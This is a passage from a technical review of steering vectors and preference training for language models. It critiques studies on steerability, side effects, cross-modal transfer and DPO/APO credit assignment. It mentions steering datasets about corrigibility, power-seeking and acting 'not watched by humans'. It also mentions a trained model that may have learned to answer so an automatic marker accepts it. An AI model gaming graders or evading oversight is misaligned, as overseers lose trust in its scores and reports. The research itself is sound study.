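The number of pairs is a poor guide to the quality of a steering vector if the pairs all resemble one another. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, studied models that process recorded speech. They computed a vector for voicing (the vibration of the vocal folds that separates /b/ from /p/) by subtracting the average of all unvoiced consonants from the average of all voiced ones, and did the same for seven other features of speech sounds. With about 256 random samples on each side, the cosine similarity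 to the full vector was already close to 1.

When Choi and colleagues used only one pair of sounds, the cosine stayed around 0.5, even with hundreds of recordings of each sound. Four random samples on each side did about as well. They think this is because two sounds often differ in several features. For example, /b/ and /s/ differ in voicing, where the mouth forms the sound, and whether air flows continuously. More recordings of the same pair average out the speaker and the neighbouring sounds, but the two sounds always differ in all three features. With many pairs, the differences in the other features vary from pair to pair and partly cancel.

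Averaging doesn't completely cancel the other differences between sounds. Choi and colleagues found that the full vectors for voicing, nasality and sonority point in similar directions. Nasal sounds such as /m/ are always sonorant, and sonorants are almost always voiced, so the average voiced consonant is more nasal than the average unvoiced one. The full vector for voicing therefore contains some nasality, even though it is very stable.

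The same can happen with behaviours. A systematic off-target difference is in both the 150-pair and the 500-pair vector, so it raises the cosine between them. In Panickssery and colleagues' example of a pair for refusal, the refusing option says "I cannot support acts of plagiarism" and the other option gives impersonal advice. If most pairs are like this, the vector may also capture talking about oneself as an assistant. Another of their examples suggests this. Asked a harmless question about its favourite planet, the model with the refusal vector added replied that as an AI it has no personal preferences. With the vector subtracted, it spoke as a space enthusiast and chose Earth. The example isn't conclusive, because the first answer could count as a mild refusal, but recomputing the vector from more pairs of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter.

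### Many vectors with the same effect

One might hope to settle it by testing whether the vector works. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that this is not enough, because many different vectors produce the same behaviour. For a small strength $\alpha$, adding $v$ to an activation $h$ changes the model's output logits $o$ approximately in proportion:

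$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each logit responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. If there is a direction $v_0$ with $Jv_0=0$, adding it changes no logit, so $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. The steering vector is then *non-identifiable*, because no test of the output can distinguish between these infinitely many vectors.

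The mathematics is sound, but it holds only approximately, for small changes. $J$ also differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. Since a model has far more logits than coordinates in an activation, there may be no direction with exactly zero effect. In practice the argument depends on directions with a very small effect, and how many of these exist is an empirical question.

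The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 50 pairs for each of five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Classifiers scored how strongly the output showed each trait. In the first test, the researchers added to each steering vector a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The average difference in scores was between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. In the second test, they compared the mean difference with a principal component computed from the same pairs. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores they produced never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

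Both tests compare one steered model with another, so the differences would also be small if neither vector did much. This is a particular worry where the two vectors point in partly opposite directions, as they did for sentiment in Llama. The researchers do report that their vectors shift behaviour in the intended direction. Their test on new topics and genres also produced some larger gaps, of about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts. They attribute these gaps to noisier classifier scores, which is not very convincing because noise spreads the scores out and should make a difference measured in standard deviations smaller.

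A further test directly measured how much adding a random vector, as long as the steering vector, changed the next-token logits. It moved them 54% to 105% as much as steering had, which is a large change for a direction that is supposed to have no effect. The paper notes that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further. The shift from adding the random vector was 0.47 to 0.73 times the shift from replacement. But replacement both removes the steering vector's effect and adds the random vector's. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, the combined shift is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as either, so the ratio would be about 0.71 even if every direction affected the output equally. Qwen's ratios were all close to this value, between 0.67 and 0.73.

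The experiments therefore give some support to the claim that quite different vectors can produce similar scores for one trait, but little to the stronger claim that most directions have no effect on the output. Using his 36 sets of questions, Braun computed vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction or five worked examples. These vectors also pointed in different directions but, on the whole, steered about equally well.

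A test that scores only formality can give two vectors the same score even if one of them also makes the text longer or less friendly. This may not matter to someone who only wants more formal text, but it matters for the claim that a vector represents formality.

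## How reliably steering vectors work on new inputs

A steering vector can have a large average effect and still fail on many individual inputs. Early work on steering mostly reported averages. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each input separately and found that it varied widely.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

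Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of two-option questions. Each set covered one behaviour or attitude, such as short-sightedness or willingness to accept a new goal. For each set, they built a vector from 40% of the questions, using the answer-letter method of Panickssery and colleagues, and tested it on another 50%.

To measure how strongly a model favours the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^+$, over the other answer, $y^-$, they subtracted one logit from the other:

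$$m=\text{logit}(y^+)-\text{logit}(y^-)$$

They computed $m$ at seven steering strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the *steerability*. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the desired answer by $e$, or about 2.7. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

On average, most of the vectors worked. But every set contained some questions with a negative slope, and in several sets almost half the questions had one. The sets with low steerability often had two separate clusters of questions, and in some of these sets the vector moved one whole cluster the wrong way. This shifts the odds of the model's answer without necessarily changing the answer, but it means the average describes neither cluster well.

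Braun found much the same in his 36 sets. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts used to make the vectors didn't solve the problem. Much the same sets steered well whichever kind of prompt he used, but different questions moved the wrong way. Between some kinds of prompt, the effects on individual questions were even negatively correlated. So a question that moves the wrong way under one vector may move the right way under another vector for the same behaviour.

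### Why balanced letters are not enough

Tan and colleagues looked for the cause in the format of the questions. They made "A" the desired answer in half the questions and "B" in the other half, and did the same with "Yes" and "No" in the sets that used those options. Steerability still depended on which letter or word stood for the desired answer. One set about corrigibility was easier to steer when the desired answer was "B", and a set about self-awareness when it was "A". Steering was generally easier when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", though this also varied from set to set.

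This differs from the familiar tendency of language models to favour one letter whatever the question. To see why, let $s$ be 1 if the desired answer is "A" and −1 if it is "B", and write the logit difference as

$$m(\lambda)=a+bs+\lambda(k+rs)$$

The ordinary preference for a letter, $b$, shifts the starting point but not the slope, so one can measure it without steering and subtract it. The format effect that Tan and colleagues found, $r$, changes the slope. If $k=1$ and $r=1.5$, the slope is 2.5 when the desired answer is "A" and −0.5 when it is "B". A balanced set then has an average slope of 1, which looks like success even though steering pushes the model away from the desired answer on half the questions.

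Balancing the pairs removes the letter's contribution from the vector only if that contribution is the same in every pair. Suppose "A" contributes $\ell_1$ more than "B" when "A" is the desired answer, and $\ell_2$ more when "B" is. The first kind of pair then adds $\ell_1$ to the vector and the second subtracts $\ell_2$, so the balanced average still contains $(\ell_1-\ell_2)/2$. Even a vector with no contribution from the letters could produce a format effect, because the later layers process it together with the prompt and may respond to it more strongly in one format than in the other. Tan and colleagues did not establish which of these happens.

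In some sets, the answer format explained much of the variation between questions. In others it explained little, and most of the variation remains unexplained. The format had this effect even though the pairs differ in a single token, which the researchers had balanced, so less tightly controlled pairs may be affected too.

### Changing the prompt and the questions

A vector is most useful if it still works when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues built vectors under a standard system message (text that sets the assistant's role before the conversation starts) and tested them after adding a sentence to the user's prompt that encouraged or discouraged the steered behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. They also built vectors under a system message that encouraged the behaviour and tested them with a user prompt that discouraged it, and did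 the reverse.

Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt were mostly easy to steer under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so it would still be 1 if every slope fell by half. On average the slopes did fall, especially for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer less well between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved differently, although this correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

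These tests changed the instructions but kept the multiple-choice questions. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) changed the questions too. They built vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from similar multiple-choice data and tested them on 540 new questions about nine behaviours. Half the questions posed a choice in ordinary language, and half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Llama 3 70B scored each answer for the behaviour and coherence.

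Moderate steering worked on held-out questions from the original data but made no obvious difference on the new questions, apart from a faint trend at low strengths. Hao and colleagues conclude that steering is reliable only *in-distribution*, meaning on inputs from the same source and in the same format as the data used to build the vector. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A vector built from one pair of descriptions, such as "Strategize to maximize control over decision-making processes" and a request to defer to humans, did not work well on the multiple-choice questions, though it worked better in the larger model.

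Their conclusion is probably too general. The main results average over all nine behaviours, which differ so much in steerability that the average could hide a few successes. In addition, Panickssery and colleagues changed free-form answers with vectors from multiple-choice pairs. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat success on multiple-choice questions as evidence that a vector will work in conversation.

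Reliability could also depend on the model. Tan and colleagues found that the same sets tended to be steerable in both of their models (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that the data matter more than the model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, compared up to 36 models from 14 families and found large differences between models. But they did not test vectors averaged from contrasting pairs. Two of their three methods, function vectors and task vectors, extract a vector from prompts with several worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. The aim is for the model to do the task without seeing the examples.

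With default settings, function vectors succeeded in only 20% of the combinations of model and task, where success means reaching 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give. An extensive search over settings raised this to 52%. Task vectors succeeded in 35%. The third method, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at different layers to make its answers more factual. It gave little or no improvement on most of the ten models Da Silva and colleagues tested. These results show that success with one model is weak evidence of success with another, at least for related methods, but they don't measure how often vectors from minimal pairs fail.

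### Predicting which vectors will work

If reliability depends largely on the data, one might be able to predict it from the activations before steering. Braun tested two predictors. The first is how well the differences from individual pairs agree with their average. With $d_i$ for the difference from pair $i$ and $\bar d$ for the steering vector, the agreement is the mean cosine

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i,\bar d)$$

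Shuffling which positive example is paired with which negative one can change this number, even though it leaves the steering vector unchanged. The second predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. In Braun's data, higher agreement and clearer separation went with larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

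Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|\bar d\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the summed variances of the positive and negative activations over all coordinates. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. Agreement between pairs predicted steerability nearly as well.

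Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known true direction to find out why the ratio predicts success. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the averaged vector recovered that direction. But the simulation contained no systematic off-target difference, because only the true feature had a different distribution on the two sides and the other features were random noise.

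Such a difference would raise the ratio. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the average difference was (1, 0.5, 0) for concept, length and topic. Without the length difference, it would be (1, 0, 0). If the variances stay the same, the length difference raises the ratio by 25%, because 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. But it also lowers the vector's cosine with the concept from 1 to 0.89.

Braun's experiment with different kinds of prompt supports the same conclusion. When he put an instruction before each question, encouraging the behaviour in one half of the pair and discouraging it in the other, the pairs agreed so closely that for most behaviours ten of them gave nearly the same vector as 500. Yet these vectors steered no better overall. The likely reason is that every pair used the same two instructions, so the differences agreed partly because of that shared wording. High agreement and clear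 separation show that the pairs have something in common, but this may not be the intended contrast. The predictors are more useful for screening out vectors, since a low score suggests that a vector will be unreliable. Both studies measured success only on multiple-choice questions.

### Filtering a vector or splitting it into parts

Other researchers have tried to improve the vector itself. Several use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to express an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or French.

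Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, keep only the autoencoder features whose average activation differs most between the positive and negative texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, they keep between 1,000 and 10,000 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features. They then rebuild the activations from those features and compute the vector as usual.

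One experiment tested six behaviours on 50 prompts each and counted how many more answers showed the behaviour with steering than without. For steering vectors computed as a difference of averages, filtering raised this gain by 4 to 10 percentage points for five behaviours and lowered it by 2 points for the sixth, refusal.

These figures use the best of four filter sizes for each behaviour. With one filter size for all six behaviours, the average gain is between 19.0% and 23.3%, depending on the size, compared with 19.7% without filtering. With 50 prompts, a single answer changes the score by 2 percentage points, so the improvement is small and uncertain. The filter keeps whatever differs most between the two sides. This can remove noise that varies from pair to pair, but if the positive texts are always longer, the filter will tend to keep the features for length.

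Hiramatsu and colleagues instead split the vector into parts. They trained an autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences between matched activations, so that each difference became a sum of a few parts. They steered a model with each part, had a language model describe the effect, and kept the parts with a clear and distinct description. In one experiment, the positive texts were answers to medical research questions and the negative texts were answers to general instructions. The parts included medical treatment, disease, cell signalling and references to research studies.

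The researchers then checked whether each vector had the same effect on different prompts. A language model named the most prominent change in each of 128 steered answers, and they measured how similar these descriptions were. On average, the parts were more consistent than the whole vector in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In one case the average similarity rose from 0.14 to 0.41. In the exception, the whole vector was already narrow. It was meant to represent unsafe answers in general but mostly produced talk of cyberattacks. In some settings, removing an unwanted part from a vector also changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction.

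Some of this improvement comes from the selection itself. When Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same selection to randomly chosen differences, consistency also rose, though usually by less. They also matched activations by similarity instead of writing minimal pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much splitting would add to carefully made pairs. Splitting does produce a list of candidates for the intended contrast. Someone still has to choose among them, but that is easier than judging a single vector that mixes research, disease and treatment.

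### What else a vector changes

A more direct check is to steer one behaviour and measure many others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built each vector from prompts that express a behaviour and prompts that suppress it. They applied each vector to the same 96 prompts, ranging from vague requests ("Book me a flight.") to coding problems and angry complaints. For each prompt they generated 20 answers at five strengths, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ as the average slope of the score for $j$ against the steering strength of $i$.

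Of the 67 vectors, 52 reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change in each of the Gemma models, and 47 did so in Qwen. The models were giving free-form answers to varied prompts, so the result is evidence that contrastive steering can work on inputs unlike those used to build the vector. But the requirement was modest: a vector passed if it had a significant effect in the right direction on at least one of the six groups of prompts and no significant effect in the wrong direction on any.

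Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, which amounts to 22 to 33 other behaviours per vector. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. A vector could pass the test for its own behaviour even if it changed another behaviour more. A better test of whether a vector isolates one behaviour would require that behaviour to change the most.

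Even well-made pairs can produce vectors with side effects. A vector that makes answers more concise, for example, should also reduce explanation, because a concise answer has less room for it. But many vectors also made answers more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the vectors' effects. The strongest pattern in unsteered answers accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Many of the prompt pairs may also have differed in how much elaboration they called for, which could explain the pattern, but Ong and colleagues did not test this by rebuilding the vectors from better-matched prompts. Response length alone explained at most 19% of the links between behaviours.

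Comparing the vectors is a poor substitute for measuring their effects. Even the best variant of the cosine between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever vector is used for steering, while the side effects need not be. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating from unsteered text how a change at one layer would affect a later one. For the largest effects it predicted, their method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

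More pairs can reduce the damage from noise. Hao and colleagues measured how steering affected Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A vector from one example lowered the score by 60% relative to the unsteered model, and a vector from 89 examples lowered it by about 8%.

### From text to images and back

Models that generate both text and images provide striking evidence that steering vectors can work beyond the wording they were built from. Zeng and colleagues studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which each use the same weights to produce words and pieces of images. For each of eight concepts, such as happy or sad and clean or dirty, they built one vector from sentence pairs and another from edited pictures. They then added each vector to the model during both text and image generation.

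Zeng and colleagues had a language model compare each steered output with an unsteered one and judge which showed more of the concept. They averaged each vector's success over a range of steering strengths, then divided the transferred vector's average by that of the native vector, which was built from the same kind of material as the output. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as the native one.

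| Concept | Text vector applied to images | Image vector applied to text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 1.04 | 0.68 |

The ratios above 1 exaggerate how well the text vectors transfer. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the image vectors were weak even on images, so the text vectors look strong by comparison. UniAR is a fairer test because its image vectors worked well. At its middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the native effect on text. The ratios also don't compare effects at equal strength, because each vector had its own range of strengths.

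This transfer rules out some simple explanations. A vector that only made the word "happy" more likely would have no obvious way of changing a picture, and an image vector's effect on text can't come from the wording of a sentence template, because no template was used to make it. Text pairs also have off-target differences, such as word frequency, that image pairs don't share, and image pairs may have their own, such as brightness. In UniAR's middle layers, the happiness vectors from text and from images had a cosine of 0.47, far above what two random directions would give, so they share a component that is unlikely to come from these off-target differences.

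That component could still contain more than the intended contrast, because the model's associations with a concept can transfer along with it. Zeng and colleagues built a vector from English sentences and their French translations, such as "I love apples" and "J'adore des pommes". When they added it during image generation, buildings gained mansard roofs, posters became Art Nouveau, and writing turned into made-up French-looking words. The people in the images also looked more feminine, even though the sentence pairs differed only in language. The test with the language-model judge would have missed this, because it covers only the concept that the researchers meant to change.

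## Preference training on lightly revised answers

Unlike steering, preference training changes a model's weights. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The most direct way to make the pair minimal is to lightly revise one answer to produce the other. Whether this helps depends partly on the training loss.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) simplifies an older method with two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model to score answers. In the second, they train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, show how to get from there to DPO. For a reward $r(x,y)$ on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the ideal model is

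$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

So the model's own probabilities imply a reward for every answer, and one can do without a separate reward model. DPO also assumes that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Because both answers have the same prompt, $\log Z(x)$ cancels. Write $u(y)$ for the remaining part of the reward, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one. If $\ell_\theta(y)$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the log-probabilities that this model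 and the reference model give to the answer, then

$$u(y)=\beta\,\bigl(\ell_\theta(y)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr)$$

With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(u(y_c)-u(y_r)\bigr)$$

The score $u(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if less probable. Both scores start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10, the scores become 1 and −1, and the loss falls to 0.13.

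### Which difference gets the credit

The loss depends only on the total log-probability of each answer, which is a sum over its tokens. Any change that makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one reduces the loss, even if it has nothing to do with why someone preferred that answer. The *credit-assignment problem* is working out which differences between the answers explain the preference.

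If the two assessments of Emily are identical until one calls her "technically strong" and the other calls her "supportive", every token before that point has the same context in both, so its contributions cancel exactly. Later tokens follow different words, so their contributions cancel only approximately. But if the chosen assessment also uses bullet points, the model can reduce the loss by learning to write bullet points.

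An easy difference can also crowd out a harder one. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\bigl(u(y_r)-u(y_c)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\bigr]$$

The factor $\sigma(u(y_r)-u(y_c))$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to score $y_c$ above $y_r$. If learning to favour bullet points makes $y_c$ score 4 higher than $y_r$, the factor drops to 0.018, and the pair then has little further effect on how the model describes Emily.

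*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) considers a prompt with six instructions, A to F, where the chosen answer follows only A to D and the rejected one follows only D to F. Training on this pair can teach the model that following E and F is bad. To avoid this, the paper reverses each instruction in the prompt that the chosen answer broke, so that the chosen answer follows all six. For example, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words".

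Huang and Goyal (2025) examined what models learn from ordinary pairs in *DCRM*. They had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected answers in 200 training pairs. It then did the same for 200 answers from the trained model and the original model's answers to the same prompts. In the model they examined most closely, the two sets of differences had similar distributions, both for relevant qualities such as helpfulness and for irrelevant ones such as tone. The model picked up differences roughly in proportion to how often they occurred in the training pairs.

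### Revising an answer upwards

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model correct the answers of the model they were training, to reduce the number of irrelevant differences. Their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), uses the original answer as the rejected one and the correction as the chosen one. They prompted the stronger model to act as a teacher and "minimally improve" a student's answer by making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying everything else.

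In one example, the user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote that two of them are in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrected this to three, but also added a remark about Paris's status as a culinary capital and removed a closing question to the user. Only the first change fixes an error, but a model trained with DPO can learn from all three.

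Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from existing pairs instead. They give GPT-4 both answers and have it revise the rejected one where it falls short, using the chosen one as a guide. The revised answer keeps the style of the rejected answer but adds what was better about the chosen one, which it replaces in the pair.

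With plain DPO, training on the modified pairs instead of the original ones raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy from 61.3% to 63.4% on question answering and from 48.3% to 49.1% on mathematics. The results for general instructions are less clear. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the answers with those of a baseline model, Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 16.0% to 20.6%, but its uncorrected win rate fell from 14.8% to 14.4%. The answers were about a quarter shorter, so the main benefit may have been that the model no longer learned to write at length.

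Jiang and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to the tokens that differ between the two answers. A token with probability $p$ gets the weight $1+\min(1/p,\delta)$ if it differs and 1 if it doesn't, where $\delta$ caps the extra weight. This raised the length-corrected win rate to 22.4% with the modified pairs but only to 17.7% with the original pairs, so most of the improvement came from modifying the data.

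### Planting errors in a good answer

One can also start with a good answer and damage it. Meta did this when it trained the version of Llama 3 that accepts images. It used a text-only model to add subtle errors, such as a changed object or a calculation mistake, to existing conversations about images, and then used the damaged answers as the rejected ones.

*VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada et al., 2025) tested this construction on three families of image-reading models. GPT-4o made 30,000 pairs by editing correct answers, for example by changing "four" to "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image". The answers in each pair differed by an average of 6 word edits, compared with 30 to 97 in four earlier datasets. Training with plain DPO improved the average score on ten benchmarks by 6.5% for LLaVA-v1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL.

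LLaVA-v1.5 had already been trained on the data that the chosen answers came from, so better chosen answers are unlikely to explain its improvement. Wadhawan and colleagues also found that with the earlier datasets, models quickly learned to tell chosen from rejected answers and then stopped improving at it. They attribute this to differences in style and length, which would fit the crowding-out described above. The comparison of final scores is less informative because it uses published models whose training also differed in other ways.

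A planted error may be one the model would never make, whereas a CLAIR pair corrects the model's own answer. With their weighted loss, Jiang and colleagues got a length-corrected win rate of 22.4% from improving the rejected answer and 18.9% from worsening the chosen answer with the rejected one as a guide. They suggest that language models are bad at imitating subtle flaws because they have been trained to write well. This may be less of a problem when the planted error is a simple one, such as a wrong number of planes.

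### Anchoring the two scores

Even when the pairs are good, DPO can reduce its loss while making the chosen answer less probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. This is called likelihood displacement, and according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), it is especially likely when the two answers are very similar.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore propose Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that specify which way each score should move. They test two:

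$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma\bigl(u(y_c)\bigr)+\sigma\bigl(u(y_r)\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma\bigl(u(y_c)\bigr)-\sigma\bigl(u(y_c)-u(y_r)\bigr)$$

APO-zero raises the chosen answer's probability above its starting point and lowers the rejected answer's. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more. Here are the losses for two outcomes with the same gap between the scores:

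| Chosen score, rejected score | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| −1, −3 | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, whether the probability of the chosen answers rises or falls. APO-zero favours raising it, and APO-down favours lowering it. Which is better depends on the data. If the chosen answers are better than what the model already writes, as they should be in CLAIR, it makes sense to raise their probability. If they came from a weaker model than the one being trained, raising their probability could make the trained model worse, even though they are better than the rejected answers.

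### Four datasets and five objectives

To separate the effect of the pairs from that of the loss, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets, each built from the same 32,000 prompts:

- **CLAIR:** the model's own answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it.
- **On-policy judge:** two answers from the model itself, with GPT-4 Turbo choosing the better one.
- **Off-policy judge:** two answers from other models, mostly weaker ones, with existing judgements.
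- **Stronger preferred:** the model's own answer as the rejected one and a fresh answer from GPT-4 Turbo as the chosen one.

After they removed faulty pairs, including revisions that changed the length too much, 29,000 CLAIR pairs remained. They measured similarity with the Jaccard overlap of the tokens and the Levenshtein distance in characters:

| Dataset | Jaccard overlap | Levenshtein distance |
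|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | 39.06% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | 18.05% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | 24.35% | 1,607 |

The wide margin that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report for CLAIR holds only against the last two datasets on overlap and the last one on distance. Two separate answers from the same model are almost as similar as an answer and its revision. The CLAIR pairs are 1,108 characters apart, which makes them much less minimal than Wadhawan and colleagues' planted errors.

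The five objectives were DPO, the two APO losses, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers alone, and KTO-pair, which anchors the scores to how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. Each run lasted 18 passes through the data, with a test after each pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before training, about 17 points below GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the change in points for the best of the 18 tests, followed by the average:

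| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 / −1.68 | 2.15 / 0.79 | 0.65 / −0.91 | 7.65 / 2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 / 0.56 | 2.45 / −0.51 | 0.65 / −0.91 | 4.65 / 0.02 | 3.65 / 1.60 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 / −0.74 | −1.00 / −2.89 | −1.95 / −1.63 | 0.80 / −1.99 | 2.70 / 0.64 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.20 / −5.21 | 2.45 / 0.49 | −1.70 / −2.72 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

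Some of the SFT figures must be wrong. The best off-policy result is below the average, which is impossible, and the entries for CLAIR and the on-policy judge are identical.

CLAIR with APO-zero gained the most, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. CLAIR with plain DPO gained 0.55 points at best and lost 1.68 on average, so the improvement did not come from the revised pairs alone. On held-out pairs, DPO first raised the scores, like APO-zero, and then lowered them, like APO-down, which works poorly with CLAIR.

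The clearest evidence about credit assignment comes from GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers. Fine-tuning Llama on them alone helped a little. Using the same answers as the chosen responses in DPO, with Llama's own answers as the rejected ones, lowered performance by at least 5 points. This is probably because GPT-4 Turbo's answers differ from Llama's in many ways unrelated to quality, and DPO exaggerated those differences.

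The size of CLAIR's advantage is less certain. This version of the test has 988 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of about 1.6 points, and picking the best of 18 results on the same questions favours lucky scores. On a second version with different questions, CLAIR with APO-zero still came first, but its best gain was 5.95 points, compared with 5.35 for the on-policy judge. Plain DPO on CLAIR gained up to 5.05 points there, so its failure on the first version may be due as much to the questions as to the method.

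More than half of the 7.65 points came from the trivia questions, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The model seems unlikely to have learned enough facts from revisions of other answers to explain the trivia gain. It may have learned to answer trivia questions in a way that the automatic marker accepted more often.

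On AlpacaEval with the length correction, the on-policy judge's best gain was 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this test less because the correction may fail for very long answers. That explains little of this result, since CLAIR's answers grew by 520 characters and the on-policy judge's by 386. The reviser improves clarity, correctness and engagement together, so none of these scores shows which improvement the model learned.

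### Later tests and uses

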